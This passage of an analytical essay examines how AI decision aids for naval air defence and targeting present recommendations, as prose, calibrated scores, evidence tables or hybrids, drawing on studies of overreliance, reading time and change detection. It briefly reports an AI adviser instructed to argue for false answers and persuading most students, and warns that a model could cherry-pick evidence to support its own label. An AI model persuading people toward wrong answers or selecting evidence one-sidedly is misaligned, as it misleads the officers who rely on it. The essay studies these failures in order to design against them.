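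These models were instructed to persuade people on matters of opinion. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used science, logic and probability questions with known answers. In the first experiment, 123 students discussed five questions with a GPT-4.5 adviser that argued for an assigned answer. On the last question, chosen from those the student had been least sure of, the adviser persuaded the student 82% of the time when it argued for a false answer and 76% of the time when it argued for a true one. That difference could be chance, but it gives no sign that true answers were easier to defend. Across the four experiments, true answers had an advantage only when participants had already been very confident in their own answers.

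Learning the right answer after each conversation helped students distrust a bad adviser. Those whose adviser had been wrong four times in a row followed it less often than those whose adviser had been right, but 61% still adopted its answer on the fifth question. In the experiments without this feedback, people did not learn to distrust the bad adviser at all.

A targeting model should have no instruction to mislead, but if it works from a wrong record, it will generate arguments for the wrong label as readily as a model told to mislead. The crew often won't find out afterwards what the contact was.

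### Whether honest hedges solve the problem

Supporters of prose can reply that readers respond sensibly when a model's text expresses doubt, as they did in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. If so, the problem is how models currently write rather than prose itself.

This reply holds only if the model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong, and earlier research on models' wording gives reason to doubt that it does. A line such as "this assessment is uncertain" under every paragraph would lower trust in all of them equally. Something like this seems to have happened in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), which tested three ways of marking uncertainty in a model's answers. Two of them lowered people's confidence in their own final answers, from 4.25 out of 5 to 4.09 and 3.96. None of the three changed how much more confident people were when the model was right than when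 it was wrong.

Labels can also raise trust instead of tempering it. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants gave chatbot answers with confidence or source labels the highest ratings for accuracy and trust before learning whether the answers were right, although the differences between labels were small. The subject of the question accounted for roughly five times as much of the variation in trust as correctness did, and people were more wary of medical answers than of gardening or mathematical ones. A navy that judged a label by how much officers liked it could choose one that makes them more likely to accept bad advice.

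As with a low score, the reader also needs some way to act on the doubt, such as calling the aircraft by radio.

### Errors that a reader can catch

A written argument for a bad recommendation may contain flaws that an officer can spot, whereas a bare score gives no reasoning to check. Two studies support this. In the study by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or there was no explanation. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people cited self-contradiction in 40.7% of the cases where they caught a wrong explanation.

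The best result for prose comes from a later experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which 80 students answered ten questions from the LSAT, the US law-school entrance test. Students who saw only ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were correct, got 48.5% right. Those who also read its explanations got 72.5%, better than the model itself, and corrected 47.5% of its mistakes, compared with 27.5% for the answers-only group. Students who read explanations written by human experts got 55.5%. The advantage in accuracy is too large to dismiss, although each group had only 20 students and the paper prints the same test statistic for accuracy as for corrected mistakes. One of those two figures is probably a copying error.

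Because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the reasoning, the students could compare each step of the explanation with the passage. They also faced no approaching threat, as a ship's crew might. Explanations gave no such help on the visual puzzles, where readers had to turn sentences back into shapes. In a separate puzzle experiment, students who read the AI's explanations corrected only 16.2% of its mistakes, the lowest share of any group, though the differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

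So the reply holds only when an error shows in the text or conflicts with something the reader can check. The paragraph about track 4127 doesn't meet that condition, because careful reading would not reveal the missing transponder report. Better models will probably contradict themselves less often, which reduces mistakes but also removes a warning sign.

Links to sources give readers another way to check an answer. In the study by Kim and colleagues, they were the only addition that raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, though participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time. When an explanation accompanied the links, agreement with wrong answers went back up from 68% to 77%.

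### Scores that mislead too

The last reply to critics of prose is that they compare it with an idealised score. On the LSAT questions, students who saw the model's probability for each possible answer got only 47.0% right, no better than those who saw its answer alone. Cohen and colleagues note that the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. A score that is always close to 100% is no better than prose that always sounds sure at helping readers tell weak recommendations from strong ones.

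This shows that a bad score can be worse than good prose. To defend prose in general, its supporters would have to show that targeting scores are usually that bad, or that engineers can't improve them. If a navy has enough past contacts with confirmed identities, engineers can check and recalibrate a score without testing it on readers. Measuring the effect of a paragraph takes officers, scenarios and time, and a new model could change the result.

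Even when an AI's confidence scores are calibrated, trust carried over from earlier cases can lead people to accept wrong recommendations or reject correct ones. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed a series of simulated patients with help from an AI whose displayed confidence matched its accuracy. After each case, they learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers did not assign trust at random, so differences between doctors may explain part of the pattern.

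Srinivasan and Thomason then showed people reasons against the AI's advice when their trust was high and reasons for it when their trust was low. Across experiments with doctors and laypeople, this cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. The method depended on participants reporting their trust after every case. Estimates of trust based on behaviour alone were not accurate enough, and a watch officer is unlikely to stop to rate their trust between aircraft.

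## Reading time and attention under pressure

Even a paragraph that deserves an officer's trust takes time to read, and the aircraft on the screen keep moving in the meantime.

### How long a paragraph takes

Adults read silently at about 238 words a minute on average, according to Warren's *Most comprehensive review to date…* (2019), an article for the British Psychological Society. The figure comes from a review by Marc Brysbaert of Ghent University, who combined 190 studies with 17,887 participants. Reading time is then:

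seconds = 60 × number of words / words per minute.

Track 4127 covers a nautical mile every ten seconds, so the cost of reading looks like this:

| Text | Words | Reading time | Distance the aircraft covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short warning | 12 | 3 seconds | 0.3 nautical miles |
| The example paragraph about track 4127 | 81 | 20 seconds | 2 |
| A longer rationale | 150 | 38 seconds | 3.8 |
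| 150 words on each of ten aircraft | 1,500 | 6 minutes 18 seconds | 38 |

An officer who read the last of these would use up nearly all of the seven minutes before track 4127 is overhead.

In studies that used very short passages, reading rates ran from just over 100 words a minute to nearly 400, so 150 words could take from 23 to 90 seconds. Brysbaert left out studies that asked people to memorise the text. An officer weighing each claim would probably read more slowly than someone reading for pleasure, though practice with similar paragraphs might speed up their reading.

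People may also take longer to decide once they have read an explanation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared a model's prediction alone with three kinds of explanation, which appeared word by word. The researchers started timing only when the whole explanation was visible, so their times left out much of the reading. Even so, people who saw the most forceful version took much longer to respond. Explanations made people follow the model more often, largely because they followed more of its wrong predictions, and accuracy hardly changed.

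Software could read the paragraph aloud while the officer keeps watching the map. But silent reading is almost twice as fast as typical speech, according to *A Lingering Question Addressed*, and 150 words read aloud would take more than a minute. Listeners still understand speech well at up to 275 words a minute, which would cut the time to 33 seconds. On a warship, though, the crew is already listening to voice traffic.

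### One target every 86 seconds

The Iran war's first day had roughly 1,000 targets. One person handling them in sequence would have had about 86 seconds for each, and reading a 150-word rationale would have taken 44% of that time.

This is an illustration, not a measurement of how anyone worked. Staffs work in parallel, so the 20 reviewers in the earlier example would have about 14 minutes per target. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war began. The database entry for the school in Minab, for instance, was years old. There is no public count of how many targets came with a written rationale.

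Reading 1,000 such rationales would take about ten and a half hours, less than one reviewer's 12-hour shift. A planning staff has time for that, though checking the rationales against the evidence would take far longer. The watch officer, however, has to follow a live picture alone and can't divide that work among a staff of 20.

### Searching a map and reading a sentence

Glanceability is how much a display conveys in a look of a second or two. Maps are glanceable because an operator can look straight at the red symbol nearest the ship, skip the rest and come back later. Colour and movement can also attract attention from the edge of vision, where people cannot read words.

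People have to read a sentence more or less in order because the meaning of each word depends on the others. An officer who glances at the paragraph about track 4127 and catches "hostile" and "commercial" cannot tell which the model rated more likely. Missing a single "not" would make the officer read a claim as its opposite. Designers can make text easier to scan by putting the conclusion first and giving each topic a fixed place, but this also makes the text more like a checklist.

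Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Some saw only the suggestion. Others also saw how much each fact had influenced it, with the same information presented as highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or a written description. People took 1.9 times as long with highlighting as with the suggestion alone, 3.2 times with the chart and 4.0 times with text.

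The difference between text and chart could easily be due to chance. The researchers tested text and chart in a later round, with a different AI system, so the format may not explain the whole gap between text and highlighting.

In 45% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanations. The researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation, and 87% of the people shown that explanation failed to follow the instruction. It came with an easy case in which the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and people generally spent about half as long on advice that agreed with them. An officer who already suspects an attack might likewise skim a paragraph that recommends "hostile", even if its fourth sentence contains a reason for doubt.

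The extra seconds spent on text barely helped people with no experience of AI tell its right answers from its wrong ones. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 77% of the time if it was right and 73% if it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51% and 37%.

Shortening the text to save reading time may also lead people to miss more errors. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 reasoning questions. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, with a median of 70, which takes about 18 seconds to read. The researchers estimate that people caught 54% of the errors in medium-length answers, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. But only seven answers were wrong, a few at each length, so the particular questions could explain the gap. The result is a reason for a navy to test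 several lengths, but it does not establish which is best.

### What changes while an officer reads

People often miss even large changes on a screen if they were looking elsewhere at the time. St. John, Smallman and Manes measured this problem in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, using a simulated airspace modelled on the Persian Gulf. Thirty-five people watched about 50 aircraft and reported significant changes, such as an unknown aircraft turning towards the ship. At unpredictable moments the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes.

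With an ordinary map, people took an average of 17 seconds to report a change that happened while they were watching, and 23 seconds to report one that happened during an interruption, not counting the interruption. Each 15-minute scenario contained about 36 significant changes, so one or two would happen during a 38-second read.

Those times cover only the changes people reported. Smallman and St. John's *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* reports that people using the ordinary map found about 60% of the changes. In an earlier experiment, people identified only 34% of critical changes, and their confidence fell by 26% after they tried the task. A blank screen is a harsher interruption than a paragraph beside a live map, because movement on the map can still catch a reader's eye. Trained crews should also do better than members of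 the public.

The best remedy in both experiments was a table in which software described each significant change in a few words. Selecting an entry highlighted the aircraft on the map. In the experiment with interruptions, people who had this table reported changes 57% faster than people with the ordinary map, and missed none. A high-speed replay of the missed period did not help, although people kept using it. Short written entries can therefore provide a lasting record of changes, which a map lacks.

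The benefit disappeared when people had more to do. In *Supporting dynamic change detection* (Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2016), 51 students defended a simulated ship. They classified aircraft by five cues, ranked threats by time to impact and fired missiles, while also watching for aircraft that turned hostile. Students with a change table missed 14.9% of these changes and those without it missed 13.2%, a difference that could be chance. But hostile aircraft hit the ship significantly more often when students had the table (p = 0.008).

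Eye-tracking suggests why. Students looked at the table only 2.4% of the time, but when it was on the screen, they more often looked at a changed aircraft without noticing the change. They also rated the work as more mentally demanding. Vallières and colleagues found that the same table helped considerably when people only had to spot changes.

The table on the defended ship listed every change, and 25 of the 33 in each scenario were unimportant. St. John and colleagues' table listed only significant changes and announced each with a sound. Better filtering might have made the ship's table useful to the busy students. But the unfiltered table helped people with a single job, so workload seems to matter too. A watch officer's work is closer to defending the ship. In that simulation, the most urgent threats were less than 15 seconds from impact and the next group 15 to 30 seconds, so a 38-second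 paragraph would have been too long for either.

Text also goes out of date while the officer reads it, and some facts do so sooner than others. Track 4127's distance is wrong within seconds, its course may hold for minutes, and the report of a broken transponder could stay relevant for the whole flight. Prose therefore suits facts that change slowly, while the map can keep the others current. Software could update the numbers inside a paragraph, but the officer would have to reread it to notice that the aircraft had turned away.

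### Chat messages during missile control

An officer can leave a requested paragraph for a quiet moment, but messages that arrive on their own compete with whatever the officer is doing. Cummings (2004), in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, came across this problem while testing controls for a version of the Tomahawk missile that operators can redirect in flight.

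The 42 Navy participants watched simulated missiles on a map and used a table of options to send them to new targets. Questions from a supervisor, such as how many targets the missiles had destroyed, appeared in a chat box. Cummings had repeatedly told participants that retargeting came first and chat last. Many still answered every question before turning to urgent retargeting.

People who were still answering messages ten seconds after a retargeting alert tended to perform worse overall (correlation −0.292, p = 0.008), though the correlation accounts for only about 9% of the variation in performance. The p-value looks too low for 42 people, because a correlation of this size would give about 0.06. It fits roughly 80 observations, so the analysis probably counted more than one session per person. Cummings calls the analysis exploratory. The correlation does not establish that chat caused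 the poor performance, because people who found retargeting hard may have turned to the easier questions in chat.

The experiment's setting is closer to targeting than that of almost any other experiment on chat, but its messages were questions that required an answer, whereas an officer can ignore a model's recommendation. The behaviour may still carry over, because answering a message is a smaller task than judging an ambiguous aircraft and has a clearer end.

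Cummings cites earlier research in which messages about the current task disrupted people less, and recommends interrupting when an operator is only monitoring. A targeting interface could hold routine text until the officer has finished with a contact. The software would need to identify the rare message that cannot wait, such as the report about the transponder.

### When a paragraph saves time

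The alternative to reading a paragraph is sometimes a long search rather than watching a map. Before Maven, analysts might have to compare printouts from terminals in different places. According to CSIS, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described people moving detections by hand among "eight or nine systems".

Suppose an officer needs 30 seconds to find the relevant record in each of eight systems. A 150-word paragraph that gathers the same facts takes 38 seconds to read, and opening two of its sources to check them takes another minute. The paragraph then saves

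8 × 30 − (38 + 2 × 30) = 142 seconds.

If one 30-second search would have found everything, the officer loses 68 seconds by reading the same paragraph. These search times are invented, but they show that the benefit depends on how scattered the records are. Putting the records on one map would also avoid most of the searching, without any prose.

Having time to think also changes how useful a chatbot is. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to act as city council members. They read seven documents about water contamination and wrote an essay on whether to accept the polluting company's offer. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a GPT-4o chatbot for part of the time, all of it or none. The essay scores mainly counted valid arguments and the use of sources:

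| Chatbot available | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

The reversal between the two columns is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). But no group with a chatbot differed reliably in essay score from the group without one, at either time limit. Rushed people who got the chatbot early did better than those who got it late, and this is the best-supported comparison.

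With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout recalled the main points of about two of the seven documents, compared with three for people without it. They also judged the documents' trustworthiness correctly less often, 34% of the time compared with 44%. Both results should concern anyone reviewing intelligence files. People who worked alone first and got the chatbot at the end made as many arguments as those who never had it, and their essays were less one-sided. For a planning staff, this favours forming a view first and then asking the model for the opposing case.

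*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that people under time pressure worked significantly faster when they saw the AI's advice at the start than when they saw it after answering alone. Asking officers to label a track before they see the recommendation may therefore suit simulators and planning rooms better than a live air-defence watch.

### Matching the format to the time available

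A designer can set a word limit by deciding how much of the available time an officer can spare for reading. If T is the time in seconds and f is the share of it for reading, then

maximum words = 238 × f × T / 60.

If a crew spends 5% of the available time reading, the seven minutes for track 4127 allow 83 words, about the length of the example paragraph. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about one minute, which allows 12 words: "Possible anti-radiation missile; profile also fits aircraft descending to a friendly base." The 5% is arbitrary, but even a line that short would have shown the crew an alternative that the symbol did not.

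| Time per decision | Typical tasks | Main display | Use of prose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds | Noticing a new threat, responding to an incoming missile | Map symbols, trend lines, key values in fixed places | A warning of about a dozen words, with full reasons available afterwards |
| Minutes | Identifying an ambiguous aircraft, deciding whether to strike a moving vehicle | Live map and a fixed list of evidence, including what is missing | Two or three sentences on how the evidence conflicts, when the officer asks |
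| Hours or days | Reviewing a building's file, comparing plans | Tables of options, maps, dated source records | Full paragraphs with sources, after the staff's own first assessment |

The middle row fits the Navy officers who found text harder to use than graphs but valued the evidence list when data conflicted and they had time. No experiment has tested the whole scheme, and its boundaries would shift with training and workload.

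The relevant time is the time per decision, not the length of the shift. At 5,000 targets a day, the 20 reviewers would have about three minutes for each, so their work belongs in the "minutes" row even though they call it planning. A single target can also change rows. Staff may study a building for days, and then an officer may have two minutes to decide whether a bus that has just stopped outside should halt the strike. At that point the officer needs to see the bus and can leave the paragraph from the planning stage for later.

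Deliberate planning also leaves time to act on a doubt. A note that the record on the Minab school was out of date would have taken a few seconds to read. Checking recent satellite images would have taken much longer, but planners who started before the war could probably have found the time.

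## Combining prose, evidence tables and calibrated scores

An officer with minutes to decide may have time to read a score, a list of evidence and a sentence or two of reasons. A hybrid output puts all three on one screen, so that each can supply something the others leave out. Researchers have tested several of these parts, mostly on members of the public, but none of the experiments below tested the whole combination or used military contacts.

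### A hybrid display for track 4127

For the silent aircraft in the invented example, the display might begin with the score:

> The recommended classification is hostile, with a score of 0.72. Of 200 exercise contacts that scored 0.67 to 0.77, 144 were hostile. Half of all contacts in those exercises were hostile. Nobody has checked the score in this strait.

The evidence would come next:

| Row | Evidence | For or against "hostile" | Source and age |
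| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No reply to three IFF interrogations | For | Ship's IFF, 50 seconds old |
| 2 | Nine miles outside the nearest commercial air route | For | Route chart, 14 months old |
| 3 | Closing on own ship at 360 knots | For | Ship's radar, 2 seconds old |
| 4 | Level at 14,000 feet | Against | Ship's radar, 2 seconds old |
| 5 | Military radar emissions | Missing | Receivers on, no usable reading |
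| 6 | Messages from other ships | Missing | Not searched: no access |

The prose would be short:

> Rows 1 to 3 fit an attacker hiding its identity, but row 4 shows no descent. A single electrical fault could explain both row 1 and row 2, so they may not be separate signs. The best rival explanation is an airliner with an electrical fault, which the operator can check by calling the aircraft on the emergency radio frequency and asking the radio room about row 6.

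A button would centre the map on the aircraft and show its last ten minutes of movement and the traffic around it.

The lines after the score describe its reference class, the past contacts that engineers used to check it. Without them, the officer can't tell where the 0.72 came from. With 200 contacts, the measured rate is typically within about three points of the true one, so the officer can fairly read the score as "about seven in ten". The officer can also see from the reference class that the number may not apply here. If one contact in ten in this strait is hostile, instead of one in two as in the reference class, the same evidence gives only about a 22% chance that the contact is hostile. A navy with a decent estimate of the local share of hostile contacts should display the corrected figure.

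A plain checklist would mark row 2 as met without mentioning that the chart is 14 months old, and would show rows 5 and 6 as the same kind of blank. The table avoids both problems. Like the Navy's evidence list from the 1990s, it also shows where data is missing, which a paragraph can leave out without the reader noticing. Row 6 matters most in this example because the report of the broken transponder is in another ship's message. The software still can't find that report, but the officer can see where to ask.

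The rationale explains how the rows depend on one another, which is hard to show in a table or on a map. The row numbers let the officer check each claim against a record. The rival explanation gives a second reading of the evidence, which the original paragraph and a red symbol both leave out. It comes with a next step, as a BI-RADS category does. The map shows position and movement, so the text can omit them.

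All this adds up to about 160 words, twice as long as the original paragraph, and takes 40 seconds to read. The rationale and the rival explanation alone take about 15 seconds.

### Evidence on the same screen

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested explanations alongside evidence that people could open with one click. They gave 208 people eight claims, including one that a windmill could never generate the energy spent on building it. For each claim, people saw a language model's verdict, a certainty percentage and two documents. The verdict was wrong for half the claims. People had up to five minutes to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

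| What people read | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened every document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict and percentage only | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Explanation of the model's uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The explanations did not reliably change how often people used the verdicts (p = 0.164), and this was true for both right and wrong verdicts. They also did not reliably change people's confidence or trust.

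Adding prose to the evidence did not clearly increase overreliance, which is partly reassuring. But it also did not clearly help people reject wrong verdicts, and people who had an explanation were less likely to open all the documents.

Even so, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In the earlier study by Kim and colleagues, people opened a link only about a quarter of the time. Warren and colleagues suggest that people looked more often because the documents opened in the same window, which is a good reason to put the evidence table on the screen instead of behind links. But the comparison is loose because the two studies used different tasks, and five minutes per claim is a long time in air defence.

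Some participants took statistics in a document as a sign that its source was reliable, even though the researchers had removed the sources' names. Officers could make the same mistake with a table of exact figures, which is another reason to show where each figure came from.

### What people make of confidence labels

Eight people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* disagreed about what a chatbot's "85% confident" means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

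In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, the model labelled the windmill claim false "with 31% certainty". The researchers calculated that figure from how evenly the model's probability was spread over its answers, so it was not the chance that the verdict was right. Even a careful reader could misread it, because with only two possible verdicts, 31% sounds as if "true" was more likely.

The main experiment in *When Should I Trust This?* had 5,151 participants, who each saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer. Each answer had one of five kinds of confidence or source indicator, or none. People rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and that of answers marked as low confidence at 3.62, a reliable but tiny difference. Once they learned whether the answer was right, the kind of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on their trust.

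Participants had no decision to make, so they had little reason to study the labels. A watch officer might pay more attention, but a navy still shouldn't expect much from a confidence label alone. The interviews support explaining what the number means, but the experiment did not test an explanation like the reference class in the hybrid display.

Marking doubt in more detail may not help either. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with a model's answers, half of them wrong. The answers had identical content, but the display of uncertainty varied:

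| Where the uncertainty appeared | Agreed with the model | Clicked a source link | Answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 67% | 56% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 66% | No reliable change | 62% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 67% | 32% | 65% |
| Shading on individual words | 73% | No reliable change | 65% |

None of the displays reliably changed accuracy or the time people took. Shading words made people agree with the model more often, and the increase did not reliably differ between right and wrong answers. Scores for each step made people check less. The researchers suggest people treated these scores as a substitute for looking at outside sources.

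For this reason, the rows in the hybrid table have no scores of their own. Showing a record's source and age can prompt the officer to check it, but the officer might mistake a "0.8" beside it for the result of a check. This is an inference from one study whose displayed scores were uncalibrated. Calibrated scores might have worked better.

### Explaining the doubt instead of the verdict

The uncertainty explanations in the experiment by Warren and colleagues came from a method for small language models developed in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025). The method explains which pieces of evidence agree or conflict and how they affect the model's certainty, whereas most systems explain why they reached a verdict.

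The software first measures how widely the model spreads its probability across the possible labels:

uncertainty = −Σ p × log p,

where p is the probability of each label. The result is zero if one label gets all the probability, and highest if every label is equally likely. The software then finds pairs of passages that seem to have influenced the model most and labels them as agreeing, conflicting or unrelated. Finally, the model writes an explanation based on the top three pairs.

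The evidence that people preferred the new method's explanations is weak. Twelve people ranked explanations for 40 claims. For overall quality, they put one from the new method first 68% of the time and one from an ordinary prompt first 33% of the time. But each ranking included explanations from two versions of the new method and only one from the ordinary prompt, so random ranking would have put the new method first 67% of the time. The new method did somewhat better on helpfulness, at 73%.

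The explanations also left out much of what the software had supplied, mentioning at most 44% of the selected pairs. Current models probably follow such instructions much better, but a hybrid display shouldn't rely on that. Ordinary software can check which rows a rationale cites and flag any uncited row that counts against the recommendation.

Sun and colleagues did not test whether their explanations improved decisions. Warren and colleagues tested theirs and found no reliable effect on which verdicts people used. Some participants found the explanations useful for judging when to trust the system less, while others found them confusing. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints both papers, so it adds no further experiment on this question.

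The second sentence of the rationale for track 4127 gives a reason for doubt, which is that two signs of an attack may have one innocent cause. An officer could use that in deciding whether to call the aircraft, but the experiments so far give little evidence that such sentences change what people do.

### Directing people to doubtful points

A planning staff may have to check several pages of text rather than one contact. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built a tool for this and tested it on 18 regular users of language models, aged 18 to 26. Each person reviewed two model-written texts before passing them to an imaginary teammate, and could check five points in each. One text had a label of low, medium or high support on every sentence. For the other, U-Lens ranked the most doubtful points, explained what might be wrong with each and suggested a way to check it.

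| Result | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time for the task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on points without an error, out of five | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Judgements that were right after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The savings in time and wasted checks are unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in correct judgements could be. U-Lens therefore helped people choose what to check but did not clearly help them reach the right answer. The sample may also be even smaller than it appears, because 18 people cannot average 0.13 wasted checks. That average is possible with 16 people, as are the other figures for checks and judgements.

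The ranking also narrowed what people read. One participant said there was "no way" they would verify a sentence that U-Lens had not marked. In a building's file, an unmarked sentence could give the date of the last inspection. Eight of the 18 participants said that the explanations contained too much information or overlapped, even though they were not under the time pressure of an approaching aircraft.

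### How a hybrid can fail

The prose can go out of date and contradict the score. Suppose track 4127 turns towards the air route and its score falls to 0.45, but the screen still shows a rationale from 40 seconds earlier with reasons to think the track is an attacker. The officer may trust the prose over the score because the prose gives reasons. Software should show when the rationale was written and fade it out as soon as any row it cites in the evidence table changes.

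Disagreement between the prose and the score is sometimes useful. The language model might receive the message about the broken transponder, which the classifier cannot use, and write that the aircraft is probably an airliner while the score stays at 0.72. Instructing the model to support the score would make the display look consistent but discard the best evidence available. It would be better to show the conflict and the row of the evidence table that causes it.

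Officers may also read only the prose. In the study by Warren and colleagues, some participants skipped documents even though they had more time than a watch officer would. Participants who trusted the system more also reported using the evidence less, though the correlation was modest (−0.29). Showing the table first and the rationale only on request might help, but an officer in a hurry could then miss the sentence that explains how the evidence conflicts.

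A subtler failure occurs when the same model selects the evidence and writes the rationale. If the model favours "hostile", it may fill the table with rows that support that label. Every claim in the rationale then has a supporting row, and the table looks like independent confirmation. Warren and colleagues warn that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive.

To prevent this, ordinary software could fill in the same rows of the evidence table for every aircraft and show any that are blank. The model could add rows, but the display would mark them as the model's choice. A second model could write the rival explanation, though it would miss the same things as the first if both had the same records. The designers of a fixed list may also leave out a kind of evidence that later matters. But a navy can inspect one list before a deployment more easily than it can inspect thousands of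 a model's selections during the deployment.

Clutter is the most predictable failure. Full displays for 40 aircraft would contain about 6,400 words and take 27 minutes to read, so the interface should show the full display only for a contact the officer selects. For other aircraft that need attention, one line could be enough: "Hostile, about 7 in 10; could be an airliner with a fault; two records missing." This line takes four seconds to read, but it omits the reference class, so it is safe only if the score is already calibrated to local conditions.

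### An experiment to choose between the formats

A navy could settle much of the argument with one simulator experiment modeled on *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), which assigned 290 people to five conditions with the same underlying task. The conditions included a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with alternative interpretations, and evidence with no recommendation.

The naval version would need trained watch officers. In each format, the map would stay live and officers could open every underlying record with one click:

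- a map with the score and its reference class
- the same display with the evidence table
- a map with a paragraph that states the score and all the facts in the table
- a map with the full hybrid

Comparing the second format with the fourth would show what the written rationale and rival explanation add to a good table. Comparing the third with the fourth would show whether breaking a paragraph into parts makes it safer. Comparing the first with the third would test the critics' main objection, that a paragraph makes weak recommendations harder to recognise than a score does.

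Suppose 64 officers each judge 80 contacts, 20 in each format, and instructors plant six wrong recommendations in every 20. Some of the wrong recommendations should label an airliner hostile and others should label an attacker civilian, so that general caution doesn't look like good judgement. They should also differ in how an officer could catch them. In a third of them, the software's reasons would contradict the facts. In another third, a record would be out of date, and in the rest, the decisive report would be in a system that the software cannot search. Prose might help officers catch contradictions, and a table might help them catch outdated records, but an average over all the mistakes could hide both effects.

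Officers would have 20 seconds for half of the contacts and 90 seconds for the rest, for a total of at most 73 minutes of decisions. They could not read the whole hybrid in 20 seconds, so the shorter limit would test whether they can find what they need in a cluttered display. Instructors should rotate both the contacts shown in each format and the order of the formats, so that easy cases and fatigue don't bias the comparison.

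*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* recommends measuring objective performance and recovery from errors, not only confidence and trust. In this experiment, that would mean:

| Measure | How to collect it |
| --- | --- |
| Discrimination | Officers accept or reject each recommendation and rate their trust in it |
| Comprehension | On some contacts the screen goes blank, and officers name the missing evidence, the best rival explanation and a fact that would change the label |
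| Speed | Time to each decision, and changes elsewhere on the map that officers miss |

The trust ratings would give the pairwise measure of discrimination used earlier. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* uses another pair of measures, which separate discrimination from a general readiness to say yes. Let H be the share of right recommendations that officers accept and F the share of wrong ones. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, in standard deviations. Then

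discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

caution: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

Suppose officers accept 90% of right recommendations and 40% of wrong ones with one format, and 75% and 20% with another. They distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones about equally well with both formats (d′ is about 1.5). They accept fewer wrong recommendations with the second because they are more cautious about accepting any recommendation (the criterion, c, rises from −0.51 to 0.08). The navy might get the same result by telling officers to be more careful, without buying a new display.

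The experiment would collect 384 judgements of wrong recommendations for each format. If officers accepted 50% of them with one format and 40% with another, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the judgements are independent, although each officer makes several. A pilot study should therefore set the final sample size.

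Planting errors in 30% of cases would also keep officers unusually alert. A second session could include a single wrong recommendation after 100 sound ones, which would better resemble working with software that is usually right. With 16 officers per format, though, only very large differences between formats would be detectable in that session.

The navy should decide in advance what result would change its choice. For example, it could adopt the hybrid only if officers accept at least ten percentage points fewer wrong recommendations than with the table alone, without rejecting more right ones or missing more changes on the map. If the two perform about equally, the table is the better choice because it takes less time to read. It is also easier to maintain, since the navy would have to retest the paragraph and the hybrid whenever it changed the language model.
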